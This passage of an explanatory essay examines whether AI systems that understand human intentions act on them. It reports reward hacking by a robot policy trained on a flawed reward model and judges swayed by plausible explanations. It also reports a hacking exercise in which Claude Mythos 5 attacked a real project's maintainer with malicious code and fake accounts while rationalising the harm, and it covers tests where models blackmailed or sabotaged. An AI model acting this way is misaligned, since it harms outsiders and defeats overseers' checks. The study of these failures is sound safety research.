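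That failure is at least easy to notice. *CriticHack* describes one that a developer could easily miss because the robot's success rate also rose. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers, and it was trained on scores from a reward model called Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which it failed and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, caused the same problem.

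The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials. The rate was 10.0% for policies trained on the true signal and 8.3% before either kind of training.

Robometer had passed the usual check for a reward model, scoring a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

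A formula shows why that matters. Developers often penalise a policy for straying too far from its original behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty satisfies

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score ÷ τ)

where τ is larger when the penalty is stronger. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% achieve nothing, and the judge gives these outcomes 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1. With τ at 0.5, the new shares are about 31%, 23% and 46%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, although the judge prefers successes, because both score far above the aimless attempts they replace.

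Robometer fails to identify the goal here, since it gives nearly full credit for a competent pull on the wrong drawer. Infants in Woodward's experiment, by contrast, reacted when a familiar reach ended at the other toy.

The formula also helps developers predict the problem. In a second task, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the policy to stack the wrong object. Training raised the rate of this error from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't raise it in the other two. To fix the problem, they re-rendered each clip before scoring it, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. This fix depends on an instruction that names the right object, but the woman at the shelf hasn't named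 any object.

### Judges that read explanations

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that vision-language models that answer in words can also exploit flawed rewards. They might do this, for example, by explaining their answers well.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., October 2026) tested how well 14 models judge answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. The models always saw the picture. They rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary explanation, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques misled the models no more than a plain explanation did. Models accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had earlier called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added,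 compared with 10% when empty filler was added.

The explanations made the judges more lenient. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers (about 12%, down from 23.3%), so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer tracking accuracy would hardly notice the change. But a model in training can attach an explanation to every answer, and it would earn extra reward whenever the judges accepted a wrong one. Cai and colleagues didn't train a model against these judges, so the size of that effect is unknown.

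Some judges were stricter when answers came with explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. GPT-5.6 Luna also became stricter, though explanations did sway it on a separate set of questions. The study used still pictures and factual questions. Explanations might be even more persuasive for questions about why someone did something, because a false account of a person's motives can fit everything a video shows.

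### Teaching a robot the purpose of its movements

Engineers can also use a model of intentions as a teacher, without having it score anything. A robot that learns by imitation is shown which motor command came next in a demonstration but isn't told what the movement was for. In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) use a vision-language model to supply the purpose. During training, this teacher receives the instruction, a rough summary of the robot's movements and a video of them, and infers what the movements were meant to achieve. The robot's network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal representation from the robot's camera view and the instruction, and uses that representation to choose movements. After training, the robot no longer needs the teacher.

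On four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from one task, where success rose from 36% to 96%, while the other three improved by about 7 points on average. The gain on physical tasks was smaller, from 62.0% to 68.7%, but with 600 trials of each version it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the robot used what it had learned about purpose. When they edited its internal representation towards the purpose of a different task, its average success rate fell to 45.2%, compared with 84.5% when the substituted representation had the same purpose. When they edited the representation to resemble a later stage of the task, the robot sometimes tried to put down an object it hadn't picked up. So the representation guides what the robot does, which a linear probe alone couldn't show.

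The robot learns to match the teacher's interpretation, whether or not it is right. If the teacher interpreted every reach towards a shelf as an attempt to tidy it, the robot would learn that too. The robot also learns from the real movements and their visible results, which might correct some mistakes but wouldn't reveal a purpose that the teacher had missed. The teacher's job was fairly easy here because it had the instruction, so it didn't have to work out from silent footage what a stranger wanted. The purpose it described was also the robot's own.

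### The dispute over understanding and adopting values

Training directly connected that robot's representation of purpose to its behaviour. But understanding an aim doesn't necessarily lead to acting on it, as Soares's example of contraception showed. Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have long argued that a highly capable AI could likewise understand human values without being guided by them. Its understanding would help it predict people, but its own aims would determine how it used the predictions.

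Matthew Barnett's 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* challenged part of MIRI's case. As Barnett read them, MIRI's researchers had expected it to be very hard to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use. Yet GPT-4 could already judge everyday situations roughly as well as a person. Developers could ask such a model whether an outcome was good, so they had something close to a usable specification long before anyone had built a superintelligence. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected, but he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was solved.

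Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values. He said the hard part was getting those values into the AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions didn't achieve this.

Engineers need to know whether a model that judges well is also a good target for training. Barnett has a point, since a vision-language model can recognise a folded towel well enough to help train a robot, even though nobody has a formula for one, and language models can similarly recognise rudeness or cruelty. But a training target also has to stay accurate when another system searches for ways to score well on it. Robometer looked accurate on the robot's ordinary attempts, yet it still trained the robot to open the wrong drawer. A model's good answers to everyday moral questions are the same kind of evidence as Robometer's 85%, and don't show that it would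 be safe to optimise against.

Yudkowsky is right that understanding human intentions doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Experiments can help show how difficult it is to connect the two in practice.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst run, it targeted a real software project unconnected with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

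In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst run in a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

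With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 added facts it attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

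MIRI's argument would lead us to expect this result, but the result doesn't prove that the models weighed the harm and didn't care. A direct question draws attention to harm that a model working on a task may never consider. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that he or she was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Across all the models, every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that made the attack seem acceptable.

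Newer Claude models did better in a separate set of 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's experiments give more support to the idea that understanding can improve behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of text.

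| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethics of the choice | About 3% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | Close to 0% |

The last result is the most striking because, in that training, the person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. That training used only 3 million tokens (word fragments), while training on situations like the test took about 85 million to get a similar result. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing it, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the principles Claude should follow. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

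In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This may be partly because the best of them had trained on more documents. Other results show that models don't always act on what they know. Reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think, so they had learned something about Claude's values that they didn't fully apply to themselves.

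Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could cause harm. By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5. It presumably used them on Mythos 5 too, in which case they didn't prevent the attack in AISI's exercise. The methods clearly improved behaviour in situations very different from the training examples, but a long and difficult hacking task may be even more different.

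### What video could add

Both findings are mainly about models that learned how to behave from text and acted by writing text or code. Video wouldn't obviously have helped Mythos 5, because it already had 16 written facts about the maintainer and could state the right conclusion when asked.

Silent video may also be a poor way to teach good conduct, because it shows what people do but leaves out most of their reasons. The examples that reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% had a similar limitation. Footage in which people explain their choices might work better, as the examples with ethical reasoning did. This is a guess based on experiments with text, and a robot learning to hand someone a can may not need much moral explanation.

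Video could help more when a system would act well but doesn't notice what is happening. A household robot might have learned every principle in its constitution and still not recognize that a woman can't reach a shelf, or that a child's hand is near a hot pan. Video also lets a judge see what an AI did without relying on the AI's own account. Such a judge could still make Robometer's mistake, but the AI couldn't mislead it with a plausible explanation.

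The intention benchmarks consist only of questions, so they can't show whether a robot would use what it sees. A better test could adapt AISI's method. Researchers could give a robot a job, such as wiping the counter, and have the woman reach for the can while it works. In some runs they would stop the robot and ask it what she wants. In others they would let it continue and see whether it puts down the cloth.
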